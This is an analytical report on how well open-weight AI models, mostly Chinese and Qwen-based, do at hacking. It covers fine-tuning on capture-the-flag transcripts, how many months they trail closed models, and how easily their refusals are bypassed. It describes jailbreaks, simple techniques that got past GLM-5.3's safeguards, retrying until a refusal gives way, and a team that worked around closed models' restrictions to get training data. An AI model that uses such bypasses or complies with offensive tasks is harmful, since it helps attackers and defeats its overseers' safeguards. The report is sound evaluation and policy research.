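Two security firms have tested newer Qwen models on finding flaws. One of them, MindFort, ran Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed on a single local GPU, using the firm's own benchmark, NexBench. *How Good Is Qwen 3.8 For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026) reports 45 validated vulnerabilities, most of them minor, so the model ranked near the bottom once the firm weighted findings by severity. Veiseh, who co-founded MindFort, recommends the model for short runs but not for chaining flaws together.

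SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compares Qwen3.6, GLM-5, Google's Gemma 4 and Claude on two codebases. Together the models found 53 categories of vulnerability, only two of which were found by all four. Qwen3.6 found the most categories that no other model did, while Claude was best at reasoning about a system's architecture. Both firms' results suggest that small Qwen models search broadly but not deeply. They also suggest that an average score can understate a weak model's usefulness, because the model may find vulnerabilities that a stronger one misses.

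### Training on capture-the-flag puzzles

Cyber-Zero trained Qwen models on 9,464 transcripts of simulated puzzle-solving that DeepSeek V3 generated from competitors' published solutions. The researchers left out solutions from the competitions used in the tests. After the training, Qwen3-32B solved 108 of the 323 puzzles, up from 71. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 23.2%, up from 13.3%, and the 14-billion one solved 29.1%, up from 20.1%.

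Training also helped on harder puzzles, but the gains were small in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B solved 26 of the 192 university-level puzzles after training, compared with 9 before. That gain is about three standard errors, too large to be luck. On Cybench it went from 2 of 40 puzzles to 7, a gain of less than two standard errors that could partly be chance. The Cyber-Zero team also found that training on more of its puzzles helped less on Cybench than on the school-level set. The team suspects that simulated transcripts, which nobody has checked by running them, don't capture the more sophisticated reasoning that hard puzzles need.

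CTF-Dojo used 486 transcripts of real runs in which a model had captured the flag, about a twentieth as many as Cyber-Zero used. Qwen3-32B still reached 31.9% after training on them. It solved 5 fewer puzzles than the Cyber-Zero version, which is too small a difference to mean much. The group's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by more than that between the two papers (43.3% and 39.0%).

The training transcripts came from DeepSeek V3 and, in CTF-Dojo, also from Qwen3-Coder, so neither method needed a closed US model. Qwen3-32B trained with Cyber-Zero solved 108 puzzles, compared with 98 for the much larger DeepSeek V3, although DeepSeek V3 solved more on Cybench, 11 to 7.

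CTF-Dojo's training puzzles come from the Arizona State platform that also supplied CAISI's hardest CTF benchmark. They probably include some of CAISI's test puzzles, so if a model trained on CTF-Dojo scored high on that benchmark, the result would be hard to interpret.

General training in software engineering did not have the same effect in 2025. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model that other researchers had trained to repair software, solved 12.7% of the puzzles, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. Cyber-Zero training then raised the repair model's score to 26.3%. Similarly, on the *CyberGym* benchmark (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), models specialised for software engineering solved at most 2.0% of tasks, compared with 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. These results seem to conflict with Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3's hacking skills as emerging from coding, probably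 because the 2025 models were small and too narrowly specialised. The 7-billion-parameter version of SWE-agent-LM scored zero on every set of puzzles, largely because it no longer followed instructions.

A more recent study, *Pen-Strategist* (2026), used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers as it practises. It reports that this raised Qwen3-14B's score on the CTFKnown benchmark from 72.38% to 85.71%, about two points below GPT-4o's. On a second set of challenges, the model's successes rose from 5 to 17, slightly more than GPT-5's total.

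The improvement is believable, but the comparison with GPT-5 isn't a good guide to the models' relative strength. Qwen3-14B without extra training solved only 5 of the 40 Cybench puzzles in the Cyber-Zero tests, so CTFKnown is either much easier than Cybench or measures something different. GPT-5 solved most of Cybench in CAISI's test.

### What eight GPU-hours bought

A user can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues assumed an attacker with 8 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker had no stronger model or outside knowledge. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 36 puzzles from InterCode-CTF, and it succeeded 58% of the time.

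Within that budget, the best method was to have the model review each failed attempt and write advice for the next one. This raised the share of puzzles solved by more than 40% in relative terms, to about 81%.

Most of the gain came from trying again. After ten rounds with advice, 6.7 of the 36 puzzles remained unsolved on average, compared with 7.0 after ten independent attempts without advice. The advice helped a little more at five attempts, where it left 8.0 unsolved compared with 8.9. Some of the early failures had nothing to do with hacking, because in about 3 of the 36 puzzles the model wrote its commands in a form that the scaffold couldn't read. A tester who runs an open-weight model only once, in a scaffold that it handles badly, will therefore score it too low.

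Retraining had much less effect in this study. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful transcripts, which took about 7 GPU-hours including collection and testing. They report better results on the held-out puzzles, but in their appendix the retrained model failed 16.8 puzzles per run, up from 16.2, so any benefit on a single attempt was very small.

The 40% figure applies only to the school-level puzzles. When the researchers raised the limit from 10 turns per puzzle to 30 on the harder sets, failures per run fell from 38.0 to 37.5 of the 40 Cybench puzzles and from 194.9 to 193.2 of the 200 in NYU CTF Bench. Repeated attempts also helped on those sets, with diminishing returns, but the model's low starting success rate limited the gains. Many real targets also limit retries. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, and Wei and colleagues treat such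 cases separately because an attacker may get only one chance.

### A small team and a much newer Qwen

*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain so far. A group of seven at the independent Vera Praxis Lab retrained three open-weight Qwen models (Qwen3.6-35B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B). The models' success rate rose on average by 23.76% on CyberGym, apparently meaning percentage points, and by 10.49% on several CTF suites combined. The best of the three solved 63.24% of CyberGym and ranked tenth on the benchmark's leaderboard on 1 September 2026. Each ranked first among models of similar size.

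CyberGym's task is close to reproducing a known flaw from a public report, which takes human experts about five hours. GPT-5 had the highest score in the benchmark's original tests, 22.0%. Judging by the order in which the team lists its models, its best model started from Qwen3.8-27B, the same model that MindFort ran on a single GPU. An open model of that size can therefore now do far better on this test than the best closed model could in 2025.

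This took 164,269 transcripts, far more than the earlier studies used. The team got some of its training material from closed models by working around their developers' restrictions. The result therefore shows what a small group can do with help from stronger models, and is weaker evidence of what it could do with open weights alone. The training tasks came partly from public vulnerability records, and CyberGym consists of public flaws, so any overlap the team failed to remove would raise the score.

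### Why a score for open weights is a floor

When CAISI or UK AISI tests an open-weight model, it measures the model as the developer released it. Someone who downloads the weights can use that version or improve it first. If *s*(*m*) is the model's ability after a modification *m*, then the ability available to a user with budget *B* is

*S*(*B*) = the highest *s*(*m*) among all modifications that cost no more than *B*

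Any budget allows leaving the model unchanged, so *S*(*B*) can never be lower than the ability of the released model. It can only rise as budgets grow or training methods improve, even if the developer never releases another version. Users of a closed model can also improve their prompts and scaffold, but they normally can't retrain it as they like, and its developer can tighten the safeguards later.

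However, this floor applies to the model's true ability, not necessarily to its measured score, which contamination or a lucky run on 40 puzzles can inflate.

Wei and colleagues argue that testers should therefore try to improve the model within a fixed computing budget and report the result. They note that lawmakers have considered a similar approach: SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that users had retrained with less than a set amount of computation. UK AISI did no tuning specific to the open-weight models, so its tests do not yet meet this standard.

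It is much less certain how far extra training could raise a model's capability above the level found in tests, especially for the strongest models. The published gains are about 10 points on CTF puzzles and about 24 on CyberGym, and the largest model in any of these studies has 122 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 23 times as many, so retraining it would take far more hardware. In CTF-Dojo, the 32-billion-parameter model gained more from the same 486 transcripts than the two smaller ones (9.9 points compared with 5.6), which might mean that very large models would gain even more. But a model that already does well has less room to improve, and its developer may have made the easy training gains before release.

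Kimi K3.1 Pro would be the most useful model for testing extra training. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its original training, so a tester could measure how much retraining is needed to restore the skill. The Qwen studies suggest that a few hundred good transcripts can make a noticeable difference, although those models' original training presumably included material about hacking.

### How far retrained models still trail

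Retraining has not brought small models level with frontier models on hard tasks. In August 2025 the best retrained Qwen in the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo tests solved 20% of Cybench, while GPT-5, released the same month, solved 73.5% in CAISI's test. The set-ups differed, and the Qwen models had only 40 turns per puzzle, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. DeepSeek V3.1, with no extra training, scored twice as high in CAISI's test as the best retrained Qwen did in its own.

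The gap on CyberGym a year later was smaller but still large. The best retrained Qwen failed to reproduce about 37% of the flaws, compared with about 16% each for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) reports that Whitzard, an agent from Fudan University, reproduced 91.2% of the flaws, so it failed less than a quarter as often as the Qwen model. The leaderboard ranks whole agents, so some of Whitzard's lead may come from its scaffold rather than its model.

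These gains also all came on tasks with a single target. GLM-5.2 did well on such tasks but stalled on simulated networks, and Qwen3-Max's PACEbench scores likewise fell as the tasks grew longer. A retrained 27-billion-parameter model would probably be more useful for helping someone who already knows which program to attack than for getting through a company network by itself.

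## How many months behind

On tests of hacking ability, the best Chinese open-weight models of 2026 performed about as well as closed US models that were four to seven months older. Most of these results come from Z.ai's GLM models. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about five months on short tasks and by more than seven on simulated networks. Nobody has published an estimate for Kimi K3, but its result on one simulated network suggests a lag of three to five months. Nobody has tested Qwen on enough of the same benchmarks to estimate its lag.

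### Turning scores into months

The usual method is to find the earliest closed model that scored as high as the open-weight model on the same test, and to count the time between the two releases. For example, UK AISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on its narrow cyber tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, so V4 Pro trailed by five months. If an open-weight model with score *s* came out at time *t*, and *T*(*s*) is the date when a closed model first scored *s* or higher, then

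lag = *t* − *T*(*s*)

The comparison has to be with the earliest closed model that did equally well. V4 Pro also tied with GPT-5.4 mini on CAISI's capture-the-flag puzzles when GPT-5.4 was about two months old. The mini version was never at the frontier, so the tie doesn't mean that DeepSeek was two months behind.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, uses a variant of the method. It takes a series of accuracy thresholds and measures how long open models took to reach each one after a closed model had. This shows whether the delay is growing, but it gives only a minimum delay for thresholds that no open model has reached yet.

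The estimated lag also depends on the end date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch counted from those two releases to October. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, only four to five months after them, or slightly more if the count runs until Z.ai published the weights two weeks later.

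Both ways of counting are legitimate. A lag counted to the present measures how far behind the best open-weight model is now. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. The time between releases measures how long developers of open-weight models took to match a given level of skill.

### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI's estimates involve an extra step. For its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI plotted 35 models using 16 benchmarks, although it tested V4 Pro itself on only nine. To compare models that have taken different tests, it uses item response theory, the exam-marking method that it also used to fill in V4 Pro's missing puzzle results. In that method, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability *p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The calculation goes roughly like this:

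1. CAISI records how each model did on each task.
2. A program tries out values for all the abilities and difficulties, and works out how probable the recorded results would be if those values were correct.
3. It adjusts the values until they fit the results as well as possible. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability, and a task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty.
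4. CAISI converts the abilities to points on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Otherwise the 285 capture-the-flag puzzles would count far more than a mathematics benchmark with 30 problems. The V4 Pro evaluation covered five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so cyber counted for only a fifth of the overall rating.

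In this model, the odds of solving a task, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ). When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, a gap of *g* points corresponds to a factor of 10^(*g*/400).

GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 and V4 Pro has 800, a gap of 460 points. Suppose GPT-5.5 has a 71% chance of solving some task:

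- GPT-5.5's odds are 0.71/0.29 = 2.45.
- A gap of 460 points is a factor of 10^(460/400) = 14.1.
- V4 Pro's odds are 2.45/14.1 = 0.173.
- V4 Pro's chance is 0.173/1.173, or about 15%.

Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so V4 Pro's chance could be anywhere from about 12% to 18%.

### Why the rating doesn't predict a cyber score

GPT-5.5 also averaged 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of hard puzzles, but V4 Pro's estimated average there was 32%, about twice what the calculation above would suggest. One reason is that a benchmark average covers tasks of very different difficulty. The calculation only works for a single task, or for a set of tasks that are all equally hard. For example, suppose that a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of puzzle, and the gap between the models is still 460 points:

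| Puzzles | GPT-5.5's chance | V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 88% |
| Medium | 90% | 39% |
| Hard | 24% | 2% |
| Average | 71% | 43% |

GPT-5.5 still averages 71%, but V4 Pro now averages 43% because it can solve most of the easy puzzles and neither model does well on the hard ones. The same gap in ability can therefore produce quite different gaps in scores.

The other reason is that the 460 points are an average over five domains, and V4 Pro's results vary a lot between them. In mathematics it scored 96% or 97% on all three of CAISI's tests, within 4 percentage points of GPT-5.5. It was 39 percentage points behind on the hacking puzzles, 34 behind on PortBench (a private software engineering test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language) and 33 behind on a test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro's gap in hacking alone could therefore be larger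 or smaller than 460 points, and CAISI did not publish a separate cyber rating in that evaluation.

CAISI converts a model's rating into a number of months by comparing it with the ratings of earlier US models. V4 Pro's rating was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro, so the US frontier had gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month. The choice of tests affects the estimate much more than statistical noise does.

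CAISI also draws a trend line for each country. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI counts a model as part of the frontier if it has a higher ability than every earlier model from the same country's developers, and fits a straight line through the frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. Actual progress is less smooth. On the five-domain scale, GPT-5.5 was 261 points above Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older, and a straight line spreads a jump like that over many months.

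CAISI fitted a separate scale for GLM-5.2 using only cyber benchmarks. It estimated that the model was as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### The published estimates

The private group Lyptus Research measured models' "time horizons", the length of the tasks they can manage, based on how long those tasks would take a person. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, the study used 291 tasks and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months.

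Epoch AI's cyber index combines around fifteen benchmarks, listed in its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most measure how well a model can build exploits, and only one is explicitly about defence.

| Source | Models | Tests | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 |
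| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All domains | About 6 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models | Cyber | 5.7 |
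| Barry at Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7, counted to October |

Most 2026 estimates of the cyber gap fall between four and seven months, but they share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch's index, as described in June, included UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and networks, two sets of results from Lyptus Research, and ExploitBench, which CAISI also uses. A flaw in one of these tests could affect several estimates.

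UK AISI reports that the gap narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in 2026. CAISI's older scores fit the 2025 range reasonably well. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored lower than Opus 4, from May 2025, on both of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, so it was more than five months behind. The evidence that the gap has narrowed since then comes from only two models, and V4 Pro's result on simulated networks would have fit the 2025 range. The 2026 range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek.

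A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. UK AISI estimated that, before Mythos Preview, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which single model is left out of the estimate. If an open-weight model follows the same trend four to seven months late, it can complete tasks about 30% to 60% as long as the best closed model can.

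### The three figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The estimates of five, more than seven and eight months for V4 Pro measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Five months comes from UK AISI's narrow tasks, which need little of the persistence that a long attack does.

UK AISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than seven months behind the frontier comes from The Last Ones, where V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier. The estimate is only a minimum because Sonnet 4.5 was itself behind the frontier, so an earlier closed model may have reached V4 Pro's level first.

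CAISI's eight-month figure combines five domains, four of which have nothing to do with hacking, so it is the figure most likely to mislead a reader interested in hacking. CAISI did publish one cyber score for V4 Pro, but it isn't enough to calculate a precise lag, because CAISI published no scores on the same puzzles for older US models that V4 Pro might have matched. V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, so V4 Pro was more than two months behind on those puzzles.

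The evidence suggests that DeepSeek's hacking ability is about five months behind on short tasks and more than seven months behind on long ones, though how much more is unknown. The general release of V4 Pro in August might do better, but neither institute has published a test of it.

### DeepSeek's claim of parity

DeepSeek's technical report suggests a much smaller gap than the eight months CAISI found with its own set of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

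CAISI's scores support DeepSeek on part of this. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks and on one of its two science benchmarks, and came within a point of it on the other. It fell behind in other areas:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 92% | 97% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 72% | 74% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 79% | 74% |
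| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software tools (PortBench) | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 63% | 46% |

CAISI singles out the last three as missing from DeepSeek's report. PortBench is private and the abstract reasoning questions are semi-private, meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. DeepSeek could not easily have trained on either, even by accident. The puzzles are public, so contamination can't fully explain the pattern.

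CAISI's result is the better guide to V4 Pro's overall ability, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and DeepSeek had a product to promote. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind overall, but it was nearly level with the US models in mathematics, where many of the scores are close to 100% and can't show much of a difference. DeepSeek's claim of parity doesn't rest on a comparable cyber test, and V4 Pro did worse on the one that CAISI ran.

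Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both. Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so there was no cyber claim to check.

### Whether testers underestimate the Chinese models

If testers get less capability from open-weight models than a skilled user would, the true lag is shorter than estimated. UK AISI says its own tests are probably slightly biased in this way.

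Such choices can change results a lot. For mathematics, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai that asks the model to lay out its answer in a set format. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. On hacking tasks the token budget can matter even more. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus Research allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. At Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase of 1.76 doublings is equal to about ten months of progress, as much as the longest lag in the table of estimates.

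More effort helps the closed models too, so the lag shrinks only if it helps the open-weight models more. UK AISI's rerun of its short tasks with a larger token budget suggests that extra tokens don't help them more, since the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. The institute hasn't tested the effect of better prompts, a better scaffold or further training. Further training has added about ten percentage points to small Qwen models' scores on capture-the-flag puzzles, and a similar gain on a model like V4 Pro could shorten the lag by a month or more. I don't expect it to remove a lag of more than seven months on simulated networks, where V4 Pro did worse than a model that was already behind the frontier.

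CAISI tried to avoid handicapping the Chinese models. It ran GLM-5.2 at the reduced numerical precision that Z.ai appears to use for its own customers, followed Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked correctly.

### The choice of benchmark

A model can lag by several months on one test and not at all on another. GLM-5.3 had caught up completely by Z.ai's CyberGym score, but its ExploitBench score was slightly below Mythos Preview's, which suggests a lag of at least four months. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

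CyberGym is probably the less informative of the two. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaw descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that the test is essentially saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the highest achievable mark. On a saturated test, a new model can match the best models' scores while still being well behind them in ability. Epoch thinks this is partly why some people saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the spring. The gap showed up on newer tests that were not yet saturated.

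Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from different years should not be compared on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. An old test is too easy for new models, and a new one may be too hard for old models to score anything. CAISI's method partly avoids this problem by keeping old benchmarks such as Cybench for the older models and using models that took both old and new tests to link the two. The link is only as reliable as those models' results, and it still assumes that old and new tests measure the same ability.

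Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, and UK AISI and CAISI did not convert the result into months. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's capture-the-flag puzzles but lost to it by a wide margin on ExploitBench, so testing them only on ExploitBench would have made Mythos Preview look far better overall. K3 may likewise be better or worse at other kinds of hacking than its exploit writing suggests.

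K3's result on The Last Ones gives a rough second estimate. K3 averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and five fewer than the first version of Mythos Preview (April 2026). The first closed model to reach 17 steps therefore came out between February and April 2026, three to five months before K3. The figure at the start of this section is based on this estimate, which relies on ten runs on one network.

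### Closed models that few people can use

Lag estimates also depend on whether they count closed models that the public can't use. The most important case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April 2026 only to the Glasswing partners. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

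CAISI's chart for V4 Pro includes only publicly released models, while Epoch's index also includes Mythos Preview, which it dates to April. Which is right depends on why the lag is being measured. UK AISI is interested in the lag because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get the same ability without the safeguards. For that purpose, the lag should be measured from when the first defenders get access, even if nobody else does. To measure how much a new open-weight model adds to what ordinary users already have, the comparison should include only public releases and take their safeguards into account.

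An average lag is a poor way to predict when open-weight models will match a particular closed model, because that model may be ahead of the trend. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April 2026, closed models in general should have reached its level around November, and open-weight models four to seven months behind them would have got there between March and June 2027.

They came close much sooner. By late September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic were writing that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, agrees that GLM-5.3 crosses that threshold. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he disagrees with Anthropic about how dangerous this is, so he had no reason to exaggerate the model's ability to support its case.

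The scores are a little less favourable to GLM-5.3. In October it had 160 on Epoch's index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had therefore nearly caught up with the April frontier within about four months, but the frontier had since risen by 6 points. In July, a month before GLM-5.3 appeared, UK AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April.

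### Does hacking lag behind other skills?

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the general lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, compared with the six to seven months for cyber. A Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also puts the general lag at four months.

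Some of the difference comes from the way Epoch counted. The general figure is an average since January 2026, while the cyber figure is for a single date, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counting from release to release would give GLM-5.3 a cyber lag of four to five months, close to the general lag. By contrast, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber (about four months) than overall (about six).

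Months are also an awkward unit for comparing skills. According to Epoch AI, the average general lag of four months came with an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. After a sudden jump like the one in hacking in April, the open-weight models can be far less capable even if they are only a few months behind.

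Hacking was clearly a weak point for DeepSeek, both in 2025 and with V4 Pro, but it isn't clear that this is true of all open-weight models.

One explanation is that V4 Pro is weak at long, unfamiliar tasks in general, and hacking tests include many of them. This fits CAISI's results, since V4 Pro was also far behind on PortBench and abstract reasoning, neither of which involves hacking. It also fits V4 Pro's poor result on The Last Ones. I find this explanation the most convincing for DeepSeek.

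Another explanation is that the developers had given their models too little practice at hacking. GLM-5.3 is good evidence for this. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled within two months. If Z.ai's account is accurate, the base model was already good enough but had lacked training on the right tasks. DeepSeek and Moonshot could presumably do the same, though Moonshot has chosen to remove cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Any lag in that model's hacking ability would partly reflect that choice, so it would be a poor measure of what Moonshot is able to build.

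A third explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers trained their models partly on answers from US models, their models would have learned a lot of ordinary coding and reasoning but much less hacking, because US models refuse many hacking requests and filters block others. The resulting models would be good at most things but noticeably worse at exploits.

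This is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require knowing how much of each model's training data came from US models and how much of that concerned hacking, which no developer has published. It also fits poorly with GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability was less far behind than its overall ability. Refusals don't fully protect US models from being copied in this way, as the small team that retrained Qwen for CyberGym showed. Developers can also teach the skill without a US model, as Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo did.

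Some people who follow the field doubt that distillation explains much about the Chinese models. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think that Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". His view is more credible because OpenAI would benefit more than most from the opposite conclusion. Lambert also considers the effect overstated, and expects distillation to matter less as training methods change. Both were discussing the models' general ability, but if distillation contributed little to that, it is hard to see how its limits could have caused a large gap in hacking.

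## Refusals, price and hardware

The lag estimates show when open-weight models reached a given level of hacking skill, but not how easily a person can use that skill. That depends on whether the model refuses, what each attempt costs and what hardware the model needs. In the published tests, refusals rarely stopped a Chinese model from attempting an attack, and attempts were cheap, especially with DeepSeek's models. The largest models need far more hardware than most people own, but people can rent it from cloud providers.

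### Refusing a question and refusing a task

In 2025 CAISI sent DeepSeek's models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak (wording that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse). R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better.

Press accounts of this evaluation give other numbers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models, which may be ranges over several kinds of request. According to the same article, CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights, but this can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. CAISI's own figures of 94% and 8% are safer to use.

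An earlier test by the network equipment company Cisco found a similar contrast. DeepSeek didn't block a single harmful prompt, while GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini blocked 64%, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Cisco's prompts covered misinformation as well as cybercrime, so the result isn't specific to hacking. Both tests measured whether the model answered, and an answer can be too vague or wrong to help anyone.

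CAISI dealt with both problems when it tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It wrote 30 requests about offensive cyber work, including planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and evading defences, each with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. CAISI also checked how much relevant detail the replies contained. The jailbreak tended to reduce it, so a jailbreak can get a model to comply but make its answer worse.

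GLM-5.2's refusals look fairly solid on this evidence. CAISI judged that the model may be more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models in the evaluation, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

But CAISI also gave the models 10 tasks from ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test, and recorded how many of up to 300 turns each model completed before it refused or a filter cut it off. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still get through all ten without refusing about one time in twenty. However, GLM-5.2 had up to 300 opportunities to refuse within each task.

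The two results differ because the user announces a harmful purpose in the 30 questions but not in the exploit tasks. An exploit task contains only a program, a flaw and a goal, and a security researcher who wants to know how serious the flaw is would ask for the same thing. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for much legitimate work. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore mainly stop people who say they mean harm. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive tasks when the request isn't overtly malicious.

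The safety nonprofit SaferAI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark on it. Such refusals protect well against misuse, but they would also block a defender doing the same work.

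In the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, but complied after a few repeat attempts. Inconsistent refusals are a weak barrier because users can try again. A model that refused a certain task half the time would refuse five independent attempts in a row only about 3% of the time.

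Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3, which Baptista and Chen of Reuters report includes training to reject malicious tasks and systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic still got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

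Anthropic competes with Z.ai, chose the techniques and used its own models for comparison, so the contrast with Claude deserves the most caution. An attacker might try other techniques, and the US models in CAISI's 2025 test still answered 8% of the jailbroken requests. The finding about GLM-5.3 itself is more credible, because CAISI and SaferAI had already seen its predecessor help with exploit work without any attempt to bypass its refusals. Even at the lowest success rate of 64%, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

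### Why the other safeguards stay behind

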